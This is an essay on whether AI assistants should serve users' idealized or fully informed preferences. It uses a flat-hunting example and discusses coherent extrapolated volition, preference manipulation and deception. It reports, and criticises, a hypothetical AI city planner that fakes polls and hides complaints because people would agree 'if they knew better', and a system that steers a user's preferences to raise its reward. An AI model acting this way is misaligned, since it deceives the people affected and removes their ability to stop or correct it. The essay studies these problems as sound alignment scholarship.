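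Mara's preferences become circular at the second stage, because she gave the features different weights in each comparison. The assistant should ask her about the weights instead of deleting one of her conclusions. She may have no answer, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality does not require one. Someone who cannot rank two options can avoid a losing series of trades by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. So Mara would do better to admit that she cannot rank B and C than to keep all three of her circular preferences.

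People who hold different values and weigh them differently can make the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions may reveal too little about a person's values, and suggest that language models could help because they have learned how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest".

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that nobody can remove the distortions from people's preferences without a view about what counts as a distortion. They propose "thick models of value", which make such views explicit and record why people want things and how their values fit together. In one prototype, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what they think the chatbot should attend to, such as kindness or support, rather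 than slogans. If two values conflict, a broader one may explain when each should take priority. For example, respect for the listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

Edelman and colleagues describe this work as still mostly theoretical. They want their models to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, which is a step toward a substantive idealization. That may suit a social media company that wants to stop rewarding compulsive scrolling, but many requests are about taste, including Mara's request for a wedding speech. In another of their examples, a user asks about health, and an assistant clarifies that she means "vitality and joy" and not a longer life. She may have meant that from the start, or she may have liked the assistant's suggestion. Edelman and colleagues warn that these two cases are hard to tell apart in long conversations with an AI system.

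### What an assistant may correct

An assistant can legitimately correct a step in the user's reasoning that conflicts with a rule or aim she already accepts. It should show her the step and let her draw the conclusion. If she has asked for the cheapest flat and the assistant finds an error in her sums, the choice she makes after correcting it is good evidence of what she intended.

If Mara's preferences are inconsistent, the assistant can point out the conflict and show her every way to resolve it, including leaving two flats unranked. If it finds a pattern that might be a bias, it can describe the pattern neutrally, for example by telling her that she chose the longer answer nine times out of ten and asking whether she wanted the extra detail. Her reply is useful but not conclusive evidence, because people's views about their own rationality are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a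 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side. A developer should therefore record what Mara says before the assistant starts to argue.

Shah and colleagues suggest that developers might learn a model of human biases and use it to correct people's verdicts. Such a model could remove the effect of the order in which raters see two answers, since hardly anyone wants that to matter. But correcting for caution or a liking for detail means deciding what people want, and the developer should disclose that decision and let users reject it. If Mara says she cannot choose between B and C, the developer should record that rather than force a ranking, which would train the reward model on a preference she does not have.

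## Extending the user's reflection

Mara may know the relevant facts about flats B and C, picture both accurately, reason without mistakes and still not know which she wants. An assistant could then help her think for longer. Google DeepMind's standard is the extreme case of this, since its hypothetical judge has unlimited ability to reflect.

More thought could help Mara find an argument she had not considered, or notice that two of her aims conflict and decide which matters more. She might also question the aims themselves, and ask whether she wants to be someone who arranges her life around a job she doesn't much like. Further facts would not answer that question, since on Hume's view full information is compatible with any end.

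This idealization is the furthest from anything a user does. A little help with facts can have the same effect as complete knowledge. Once Mara has seen the £140 for heating, learning everything else about the boiler would not make A the cheapest flat. We can't be sure that a little reflection will have the same effect as unlimited reflection, because an evening's thought may point toward one answer and a year's thought toward another. Nobody has ever reflected without limit, so nobody can check a claim about where Mara would end up if she did.

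Reflection may also create the preference that it seems to uncover. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which proposes using AI-guided dialogue to help people express their values, describes preferences in new situations as forming through reflection rather than existing beforehand. It cites consumer research in which people who thought about trade-offs stated more stable preferences. That is a good reason to help Mara think, but even a stable preference could have been different if she had thought about the trade-offs differently.

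### Coherent extrapolated volition

The fullest account of extended reflection is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he asked for box A. Mara made the same kind of mistake when she approved flat A.

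Yudkowsky then extends the idea from one fact to everything a person might learn or become. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Knowing more covers cases like Fred's, while thinking faster covers better solutions a person would find with more time.

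The clause about the people we wish we were covers conflicts within a person. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself he is protecting others, but he actually hates Steve and believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The clause about growing up together means that the AI should model how people influence one another, not just what each would conclude alone. People's wishes also determine which of their desires the AI should extrapolate and how it should interpret the result.

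Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation.

| Measure | Meaning | What it might mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | She would prefer B or C depending on which friend she happened to talk to |
| Muddle | How much the wish contradicts itself | In B she would long for the shorter commute, and in C she would resent the rent |
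| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to her present self | She accepts B over A at once, would need months of argument to accept leaving her job, and could not understand some still more distant wish at all |

The word "coherent" adds the further requirement that the AI should act on extrapolated wishes only where many people's wishes strongly agree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of a world in which nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine without interfering in people's choice of toppings.

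Arbital advises suspecting the method of extrapolation if people's extrapolated wishes agree about nothing. It also warns against trying a dozen methods until one passes, because that method would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were hidden.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover, and treats CEV as the purest form of that idea. It retells a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's as a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist discover that they share one volition. In the original, the two sides converge only on advice about method, which is to extrapolate everyone's volition and not trust one's present self. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether careful projects with different values would still have something to fight over. So CEV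 does not assume that people's wishes converge, but it gives an AI little to do if they don't.

Yudkowsky meant CEV for all of humanity, and Arbital describes it as too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI that a project builds. But crazy88 and a co-author point out that extrapolating humanity's volition may require extrapolating individuals' volitions first. They call the individual version Personal CEV, and it is close to what an assistant would attempt if it tried to work out what Mara would want after unlimited reflection.

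Some philosophers hold a similar view about value in general, that Mara should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. That view has problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and an assistant that tries to extend her reflection faces all three.

### Circularity: who decides how Mara should reflect

Somebody has to decide what counts as good reflection. Mara could think alone or with friends, in a calm mood or an angry one, for a week or for a century. If the developer decides, the choice will reflect the developer's values. A calm mood may not always be best, since a person who has put up with a bad job for years may see it more clearly when she is angry.

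Mara could decide for herself how to reflect. But she may be as unsure about that as she is about where to live, and she could be wrong. If she likes to settle things quickly and never reopen them, her procedure will leave her with whatever she thought first. It is also unclear why her views about procedure should take priority over everything else she cares about.

It is circular to say that Mara should reflect in the way she would choose if she had reflected well, because we need to know what reflecting well is before we can identify the Mara who has done it. Requiring only that she endorse the procedure afterwards does not help either, because a conversation that persuades her to leave her job, or to stay, can easily also persuade her that such conversations are wise.

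The best reply is to start with a procedure that is good enough and improve it gradually. Mara can agree to sleep before deciding, then decide in the morning whether to consult a friend. Yudkowsky proposes something similar for CEV. The programmers try their best to get an initial method right, and the AI uses it to work out what method people would want instead.

This works well while the improvements are obvious. It is less convincing after a hundred steps, since Mara could approve each one and still end up somewhere that would have appalled her at the start. Yudkowsky also allows that different starting methods could lead to different final methods, each the best by its own standard, and he accepts this as long as the result is a good place to live. A developer who wants to know what Mara in particular intended cannot accept it as easily.

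### Indeterminacy: money first or life first

Suppose the assistant has a list of topics to discuss with Mara, and it covers the same topics and facts whatever the order.

In one conversation they start with money. Mara works out that B would save her £480 a year compared with C, and decides to build up six months' savings. When the assistant later asks how she wants to live, she thinks about it with that plan in mind. Nursing appeals to her, but training would use up the savings, and her present job pays for them, so she takes B.

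In another conversation they start with how Mara wants to live. She says she spent the best two years of her life looking after her grandmother and has been bored at work ever since. She decides to leave her job and train as a nurse. When they reach money, she asks how to afford the training. She no longer needs a flat within 30 minutes of her office, so she rejects all three.

Nobody misled Mara in either conversation, and she need not have made a mistake in either. The order matters because she treats whatever she decides first as settled when she considers the rest. Bratman's traveler similarly took flying home as settled when he weighed a cab against a bus.

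A defender of extended reflection can reply that both conversations were too short. With unlimited time, each Mara could read the transcript of the other conversation and think again, and they might then agree. If the Mara who chose B had forgotten how much she enjoyed caring for her grandmother, the other transcript would remind her. But each could also dismiss the other's choice. The saver may think that the nurse got carried away by a memory, and the nurse may think that the saver was too frightened to want anything. More time gives each of them more chances to reconsider, but also to become surer of her original choice.

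### What convergence would require

We can state what the defender needs. Write e(o) for the verdict Mara reaches if she reflects in order o. Her reflection converges if:

e(o) = e(o′) for every pair of acceptable orders o and o′

Five topics allow 120 orders, before we count different friends, books or moods. The condition also depends on what counts as "acceptable". We can exclude an order that exhausts Mara or relies on a false statement, because those are faults in the procedure. But if we exclude the order that begins with her life because it ends with her giving up a good salary, we have chosen the verdict ourselves, and the idealization has become substantive.

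We can reasonably hope for convergence when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on the person's own response. If two lawyers read the same contract in different orders and disagree about whether a clause is legally valid, at least one of them is wrong, and more time may show which. When Mara's own response settles the matter, she may reach different conclusions by different routes without either being an error.

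If convergence fails, there is no single answer to what Mara would want after unlimited reflection, and a developer who acts on one answer has picked an order on her behalf. The best reply is that convergence need not fail completely. In the spirit of Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, we can still rank one option above another if she prefers it at the end of every acceptable order. Both of Mara's conversations end with her turning down A, so an assistant can be fairly confident that she shouldn't rent it. Many people could similarly tolerate some indeterminacy about their ideals, because all their plausible reflective selves would reject some lives, such as one spent eating bricks. Extended reflection may therefore rule out some bad choices and still leave the difficult one to Mara.

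### Passivity: waiting for a better self

Suppose Mara tries to settle every hard question by predicting what she would decide after unlimited reflection. An idealized Mara who has finished reflecting can't use that method, because the prediction would just be whatever she is about to decide. She has to make up her mind without consulting a wiser version of herself. If she can do that, it isn't obvious why the actual Mara shouldn't do the same.

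One reply is that the idealized Mara doesn't have to decide anything. She may just find that she wants to be a nurse, as someone trying pineapple finds that he likes it. If we consult her desires rather than her decisions, the loop disappears. This reply works well when a desire arises by itself, but it helps less when she is torn between security and a more interesting life, because reflection may leave both desires as strong as before.

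Yudkowsky partly accepts the point. In the 2004 paper, he doubts that there is a single unifying moral theory for people to discover, and concludes that they will have to find the answer "by making the decision". Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. Similarly, an assistant can tell Mara what people in her position often come to think, as one piece of advice among others, without presenting a forecast as a decision she has already made.

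### Parliaments and weighted selves

If reflection produces several Maras, perhaps we can combine their views. Sobel raised a version of this difficulty in 1994. A person's outlook changes over her life, so Mara at 30 and Mara at 60 may give conflicting advice even if both are fully informed, and it would be arbitrary to listen to only one. crazy88 and a co-author adapt an answer from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI simulates many versions of Mara, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and some of them form a parliament where they vote and trade influence. A member who cares a lot about the job and little about the flat could give up her say on the flat for more influence over the job.

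Each member lives only one life, so the parliament also avoids Sobel's worries about amnesia, but no member has the experience to compare her life with all the others. The two writers claim only that they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

A reader of their post objected that nobody accepts a vote as the final way to compare different people's wellbeing, so it is hard to see why a vote should settle the matter within one person. The reader is right that a vote doesn't make an answer correct. If three of five seats go to versions of Mara who discussed money first, she takes B, and if three go to versions who discussed her life first, she leaves her job. The disagreement about which reflection to trust becomes a disagreement about which versions get seats. Choosing members at random doesn't avoid the problem, because if most possible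 paths of reflection would drive her mad, most members will be mad.

The rules for failed negotiations matter too. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original design, in which each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. If 1% of the members would create a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the 1% chance of that hell cancels out the whole value of heaven, so these members can demand nearly everything in return for not doing harm.

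In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky defends parliaments as a procedure that an AI could compute, not as an explanation of what value is. That is a fair defense for an engineer who needs some output, but it gives a developer no grounds for saying that the output is what Mara really wanted.

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) deals with the selves a person will actually have rather than a parliament of possible ones. In one example, Aneri has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values directing her own work slightly less than conformity, and conservation would suit her as she is now. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and that police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

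Another of Pettigrew's characters shows why we can't just ask what a person will endorse afterwards. Cheragh is considering writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find it disappointing and regret writing it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

Pettigrew's method of weighting a person's different selves does give an answer. Suppose the present Mara rates keeping her job at 8 and nursing at 5. If she stays, her future self will rate staying at 7, and if she trains, her future self will rate nursing at 9. Give her present self a weight of w and her future self the rest:

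staying = 8w + 7(1 − w)

nursing = 5w + 9(1 − w)

Nursing comes out ahead only if w is below 0.4. No fact about flats or hospitals determines w, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to how a person should set such weights. The method can help Mara see what her decision depends on, but she has to set w herself.

### When the assistant can change the judge

So far we have assumed that the assistant doesn't favor any version of Mara she could become over another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show what can happen when developers train a system to satisfy preferences that it can also change. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and give each state its own reward function, R_θ. The system's actions can change her state. A situation is normatively ambiguous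 if no single way for the system to behave is best under the reward function of every state she could reach.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates the idea and scores it at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If each moment counts according to how Bob feels at the time, his total after n exposures is:

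−100 + 100(n − 1)

After three exposures the total is +100, and the original objection no longer matters. Carroll and colleagues calculate that converting Bob is the best policy by this measure whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

Most people will feel that the converted Bob's opinion shouldn't count, but the same numbers could describe a teenager who hates piano lessons and comes to love them. Carroll and colleagues accept that the influence can look desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story, so the formal structure alone may not be enough to determine whose preferences deserve authority.

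They compare eight objectives. Five of them matter most for Mara.

| Whose preferences count | How an assistant trained on this objective might treat Mara |
|---|---|
| Hers at the start | It keeps to the cheapest flat, even if she later has good reason to change her mind |
| Hers at each moment | It moves her toward whichever state of mind is easiest to please |
| Hers at the end | It can ignore every objection she made along the way |
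| Those of one privileged state | It serves the Mara whom the developer regards as the real one |
| Those of every state she could reach | It acts only if none of these Maras would rather it had done nothing |

Carroll and colleagues place CEV among the objectives that privilege one state of a person. They see nothing wrong with this if the developer chooses the right state, but that choice requires a value judgment. Even then, acting on the wishes a person has in that state can move them away from it. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that encourages him turns him into someone who hates being one.

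The last row of the table contains their own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every state θ:

expected total by R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total by R_θ if the system does nothing

This protects every version of Mara, but it might require the assistant to say nothing at all. The Mara who wants to save would rather not have had the conversation that leads to nursing, and the Mara who wants to nurse would rather not have had the one that leads to B. Carroll and colleagues likewise found that doing nothing is the only policy that passes in Bob's case.

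The result matters for assisted judgment because they liken standard RLHF to the objective that counts the preferences a person has at the end. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. A developer who trains an assistant on Mara's verdict after a long conversation rewards it for leaving her satisfied, and one way to satisfy her is to change what she wants. Longer conversations give the assistant more ways to do this. Shortening them doesn't fully solve the problem, because some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, take only a single step.

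### An experiment with AI thinking partners

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested a short version of AI-guided reflection. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After reading one dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners without arguing for any value or recommending a choice. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then wrote their advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

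Compared with people who read the summary, those who talked with a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale away from social values and toward personal ones, such as achievement. The effect appeared with all three models, but it had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone worked through without AI. People's opinions of the model did not predict how far they had moved.

Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in either the direction of people's values or their advice. People's views can shift in the same direction without getting closer together. But the experiment is weak evidence that reflection doesn't lead to convergence, because it was brief and concerned other people's problems. The researchers also note that a sample large enough to detect a shift in the average can still be too small to detect a change in the spread.

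It does show that a neutral instruction may not have a neutral effect. If Mara gave her verdict right after such a conversation, a developer might record a temporary change in her priorities as the result of careful thought. To test for path dependence directly, researchers could give people the same topics and facts in different orders, let each person decide about her own life, and compare the decisions a week later.

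### How far an assistant should go

An assistant can legitimately help Mara reflect for an evening if she chooses the questions and their order. It can warn her that the order may affect her answer, and offer to go through the questions in reverse the next day. If she picks B both times, the developer has better evidence that she prefers it. If she picks B once and nursing once, the developer should record that she hasn't decided, and avoid training on her last answer.

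The assistant should also ask before it moves from flats to careers, because Mara came for help with a flat. If she accepts and decides to leave her job, she has adopted a new goal, which is little evidence of what she meant by her original request. Although CEV is ambitious, Yudkowsky recommends similar restraint between people. He argues that a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that "that settles it" if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees.

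Open-ended extrapolation is a poor standard for judging or training an assistant. Nobody can observe where Mara's reflection would end, and it may have no single end. *Position* (2026) makes the related objection that using CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation, whereas developers can already check a system's accuracy against outside facts. A developer who relied on a forecast of Mara's final views would also have to choose the path that led to them, which would include the assistant's own influence.

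Such a forecast can still be useful as a warning. Yudkowsky would need much less confidence to heed an extrapolated self who says "stop" than to obey one who demands something the present person cannot understand. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, that is no reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it may be a reason not to destroy the cheesecake we have. So if the assistant expects Mara to regret a one-year lease on C, it should tell her before she signs.

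Arbital also considers how to help someone whose preferences about pizza toppings are circular. The helper could work out what she would ask for once she understood the problem. If her answer would vary wildly with how the helper explained the problem, the helper can let her choose her own topping and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. An assistant can do much the same for Mara by checking both leases for hidden costs and leaving the choice to her.

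## Whether the user is bound by the informed verdict

Suppose Mara would reach the same conclusion however she reflected, and the assistant knows what it is. Mara+, the fully informed version of Mara, would want her to leave her job and train as a nurse. The assistant tells Mara this and explains it as well as it can. She thinks it over, says no, and asks for flat B. We still need to know whether Mara has to accept the informed verdict, and whether the assistant may act on it if she doesn't.

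### Advice from someone with different concerns

Railton thought that something could not be good for a person if it left her unmoved, because it would then be alien to her. Rosati used this requirement to argue against full-information theories, including Railton's. Norlin illustrates the argument with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her advisor has to empathize with them, and would then probably want her to be more tactful. But if the person lacks empathy, the advice may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

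Becoming well informed can therefore give the advisor concerns that the person she advises doesn't share. To appreciate nursing, Mara+ may need a patience with sick people that Mara lacks. Mara could then object that the life Mara+ describes is good for Mara+ rather than for her. This objection would be fair even if one advisor could fully appreciate every life, which Rosati also doubts.

An advisor can often avoid the problem by appealing to something the person already cares about. The tactless woman, for example, may want to keep her friends even if she doesn't mind hurting them. Rosati's argument is strongest when the advisor can find nothing like that to appeal to.

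Railton demands that a person's good be something that would attract her, at least if she were rational and aware. He needs a qualification like this because a man who mistakes a glass of bleach for water isn't attracted to leaving it alone. But if "aware" means fully informed, the demand rules out nothing that Mara+ recommends, since nursing attracts Mara+ no matter how little it attracts Mara.

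Rosati's own version falls between these two readings. She asks what a person would care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning when the person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information. On this view, the wishes of Mara+ matter if Mara would care about them when she is calm and knows the available facts. Norlin points out that whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is an empirical question, and leaves it open.

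Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) defends the informed self against Rosati, who claims that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should become. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If Mara is impatient but wishes she were patient, an informed self who has become patient is closer to what Mara wants to be than Mara is now.

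Beaulieu also argues that full information changes people for the better, so the changes do not undermine the informed self's authority. This is less convincing, because someone has to judge whether a change is beneficial. If Mara+ is the judge, she is vouching for herself, as almost any transformed person could. If Mara's present ideals are the standard, then Mara+ has authority over her only where she has changed in ways those ideals favor. If Mara has never wished to be more patient, for example, she could still reject the advice.

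### An advisor who has known better lives

A more disturbing disagreement would arise if, as Sobel feared, Mara+ remembered such good lives that she thought Mara would be better off dead. People can make a similar judgment when they imagine surviving an accident with severe mental damage. They may be unable to judge that life fairly because they see only how far it falls short of their current life. Mara's life may be good, and Mara+ would be condemning it because of a comparison Mara never makes.

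Yudkowsky suspected that the trouble comes from how people react to gains and losses. People measure both from their current situation, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. He proposed that an AI system turn these reactions into a consistent ranking of outcomes before giving any advice. The idealized judge would also have an accurate model of the original person, so it would know how Mara's life feels to her and count ordinary improvements as the large gains they would be for her.

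Some invented numbers show where the mistake would be. Rate death at 0, Mara's life at 60 and the best life that Mara+ remembers at 1,000, and suppose that losses count double. Measured from 1,000, Mara's life is a loss of 940 and death is a loss of 1,000:

Mara's life: 2 × (60 − 1,000) = −1,880

death: 2 × (0 − 1,000) = −2,000

Death is still worse than Mara's life, so a strong dislike of losses would not be enough for Mara+ to reach the verdict Sobel feared. She would reach it if she counted Mara's life as a loss of 940 and death as no loss, an error that a consistent ranking would correct.

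It would not correct an advisor who has made no such error and sincerely thinks a life below a certain standard is not worth living. Some people hold views like this about their own old age. If Mara+ acquired such a view from lives Mara has never led, the designers could remove it only by deciding it was wrong.

Another reply to Sobel is that Mara+ would instead recommend raising Mara to Mara+'s level. But Rosati's objection then applies again, because Mara may not want to become Mara+.

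### Evidence and authority

Mara can take the informed verdict seriously without having to obey it. A patient who learns that three surgeons recommend an operation has good reason to think again, but if she still refuses, none of them may operate. Their agreement is evidence about what would be good for her, but it does not give them the authority to decide.

How much weight Mara should give the verdict depends on whether the assistant can pass on the reasons behind it. Suppose Mara+ favors nursing because she remembers how much she enjoyed looking after her grandmother, which Mara has forgotten. The assistant can remind Mara, and once she remembers, the verdict adds little. If the reasons depend on experiences that Mara cannot have in advance, she has to treat the verdict as testimony and give it less weight the more Mara+ differs from her. Rosati's argument therefore weakens the verdict's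 value as evidence as well as its authority.

After Mara has reconsidered, the assistant's next step depends on what she has asked it to do. If she asks whether a program deletes the wrong files and it does, the assistant should report the fault even if she refuses to believe it, because her disbelief doesn't make the program safe. But the choice between B and nursing is hers, and an assistant that has made its case should help her rent B. The developer should also record B as her verdict, because she rejected the opposing case after hearing it, which is strong evidence of what she wants now.

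Emergencies are a narrow exception. If a man is about to drink bleach and there is no time to warn him, it is reasonable to knock the glass out of his hand. He wants water, so the person who stops him is acting on a desire he already has. Once someone has told him what is in the glass, this justification no longer applies.

### The city plan

Shah and colleagues describe an AI city planner that invents polls and hides complaints to push through a plan giving every neighborhood the same layout. It treats the claim that people would agree "if they knew better" as permission to do this.

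Sincerity would not help the system's case. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and they use "knowingly" very broadly. They include cases in which training has taught a system to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that a harmful action is good, as well as harm that the system makes no attempt to hide. The planner could therefore be misaligned even if it believed in its plan and published every complaint.

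Its reasoning nevertheless resembles the standard that Shah and colleagues set for oversight:

- **Oversight:** the right verdict on an output is the one a person would give if she understood the system's reasons and could reflect without limit.
- **City plan:** the right verdict on the plan is the one residents would give if they knew better.

Both look past what people say now to what they would say after an improvement. One difference is that the planner's claim is false, since it knows that fully informed people would object. But suppose the claim were true, because the uniform layout would prevent floods and every resident would approve of it after studying the plans for a month. The invented polls would still be wrong, and the residents would still not have approved anything.

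Another difference is that the assistant in amplified oversight shows a person the flaws in an output so that she can judge it, whereas the planner hides the complaints so that nobody can judge the plan. Suppose the planner also publishes everything, and the residents study it for a month and vote against the plan. The planner could still answer that they have not reflected enough. The oversight standard alone does not rule out this answer, because everyone's actual reflection falls short of unlimited reflection.

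The remaining difference after these changes is that real people can stop the project. In amplified oversight, if the person judging an output rejects it, the system cannot proceed on the grounds that an imaginary judge would have approved it.

AI developers could weaken this protection without meaning to. Since nobody can give the ideal judge's verdict, a developer may train a model to predict it, perhaps using the model of human biases that Shah and colleagues suggest. The prediction may well be better than a tired rater's opinion on whether a contract contains an error. But if the developer lets it overrule residents who have seen the plans and don't want to live in the city, the developer has adopted the planner's argument.

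The planner may also be pursuing its own idea of a good city. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives a more everyday example, in which the person who provides an AI system to help a user values her safety above her privacy. If she cares more about doing some things unobserved, the system serves the provider's idea of her interests instead of her own. The paper treats paternalism as unjustified when, among other conditions, the help is a greater burden on a person than the risk of going without it. It also notes that such paternalism often works through coercion and deception. The planner has good reason to deceive the residents, because honest polls would have shown that they wanted something else.

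### Asking for approval in advance

If people's own decisions are to count, a developer needs a way to find out which help they accept. The developer could ask Mara before the assistant begins. She might ask the assistant to tell her about costs and noise and to check her sums, but not to discuss her career. She has not yet heard from the assistant, so it cannot have talked her into these instructions.

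But she has to approve the help without knowing what it will do. If she agrees to "help thinking it through" and an hour later wants to leave her job, her agreement does not show that she accepted this kind of change. Narrower instructions avoid the surprise but leave out more information. If she asks to hear only about costs, she will not learn about the bar. She may also choose a poor method of reflection, since choosing a good one already requires reflecting well.

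Agreeing to a method is also different from agreeing to act on its result. A patient who consents to a scan has not consented to whatever surgery the doctor then recommends. Mara could agree to both by telling the assistant to book whichever flat she would choose if fully informed. If it books C and she objects, the assistant could point to her earlier instruction, but she gave it without knowing that it would lead to C.

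Holding people to such instructions can be reasonable when they foresaw the later objection. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party expects to ask for them back and wants the friend to refuse. Mara had nothing so specific in mind, so her later refusal should cancel the instruction.

### Asking for endorsement afterwards

The developer could instead wait until Mara has received the help and then ask whether she is glad of it. By then she would know what the assistant told her and what resulted. But the help may have changed the standards by which she judges it.

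Suppose one version of Mara discussed money first and took B, while another discussed her life first and chose nursing. Each then reads the transcripts of both conversations.

| Who is judging | The conversation that began with money | The conversation that began with her life |
|---|---|---|
| Mara before either | Cannot say | Cannot say |
| Mara who took B | Approves, because it made her realistic | Rejects, because it carried her away |
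| Mara who chose nursing | Rejects, because it played on her fears | Approves, because it made her honest with herself |

A developer who asked each Mara only about her own conversation would record two successes. Two kinds of help can both pass a test of later endorsement even when the people who received one kind reject the other. This test has the same weakness as counting the preferences Bob has after becoming a conspiracy theorist.

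We cannot ignore everyone whose views have changed, since all education changes people. A teenager who comes to love the piano is a better judge of piano lessons than she was at the start. The developer needs some way to distinguish her from Bob other than asking whether they are glad, since both will give the same answer.

Approval is weak evidence because people often approve of help whether or not it steered them. Suppose that 90% of users endorse fair help and 80% endorse help that steers them, and that half of all help steers. Then:

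P(help steered | user approves) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

P(help steered | user rejects) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 67%

With these invented figures, approval lowers the chance of steering only slightly from 50%, while rejection raises it much more. A developer should therefore pay particular attention to users who object, even if few do.

The developer can also ask Mara again a week later, once any temporary effect has had time to fade and she has learned how the assistant chose its topics and what it left out. She needs this information because people are poor at noticing that a briefing was one-sided. If she withdraws her approval when she learns that the assistant earned a commission on C, her first answer was weak evidence. If she keeps it, the developer has better evidence, but it still comes from someone the assistant has influenced.

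### Asking what she would accept under semi-ideal conditions

A developer might avoid both problems by asking what Mara would endorse under conditions only modestly better than her own. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines such conditions in order to say when an AI system misleads people. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a question or choice if:

1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it, and
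2. she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney gives the person limited time and doesn't assume that she deliberates rationally or draws the right conclusions from this information. The aim is to describe conditions that researchers could create, at least approximately, to see what people in them believe and choose.

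A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 30% chance that she could sleep above the bar, and would say 50% under those conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 90%, because both leave her further from 50% than she began. A statement that raises it to 60% is not deceptive, because she ends up closer to 50%.

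Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to make the user choose an option that she would, under semi-ideal conditions, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. Like Railton, Tarsney avoids the conditional fallacy by asking what would be appropriate in the user's actual circumstances.

The test is more practical than one that relies on Mara+, and it fits Rosati's point that a person's good should connect with what she would care about in ordinary optimal conditions. But Tarsney's definition of "available" can give odd results. Suppose B's landlord runs an assistant that has seen private complaints about slow repairs. No public source mentions them, so under semi-ideal conditions Mara would be 80% confident that repairs are prompt. She starts at 70%, and her confidence falls to 20% when the assistant truthfully tells her about the complaints. Read literally, the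 definition makes this honest disclosure deceptive, because it moved her from 10 points away from the semi-ideal figure to 60 points away. Tarsney could fix the definition by treating anything the speaker knows as available.

A harder problem is that Tarsney judges influence by its outcome rather than its method. Other definitions count bypassing someone's rational deliberation as manipulation, but Tarsney's depends on whether people arrive at beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. Suppose Mara would choose flat C under semi-ideal conditions, and the assistant gets her to choose it by inventing another tenant who is about to sign. It has deceived her about the tenant but, by this definition, has not manipulated her choice of flat, even though she would have good reason to complain about both the lie and the way it was used to influence her choice.

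Applying the test directly would also take a lot of work, because evaluators would have to compare what people believe and choose before seeing a system's output, after seeing it, and under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each model. The alternative is to train other AI systems to detect misleading statements and supply the missing context, perhaps by rewarding statements that bring people closer to the results of long inquiry. This might be practical, but for most users a system would only predict the semi-ideal verdict, and nobody would observe it.

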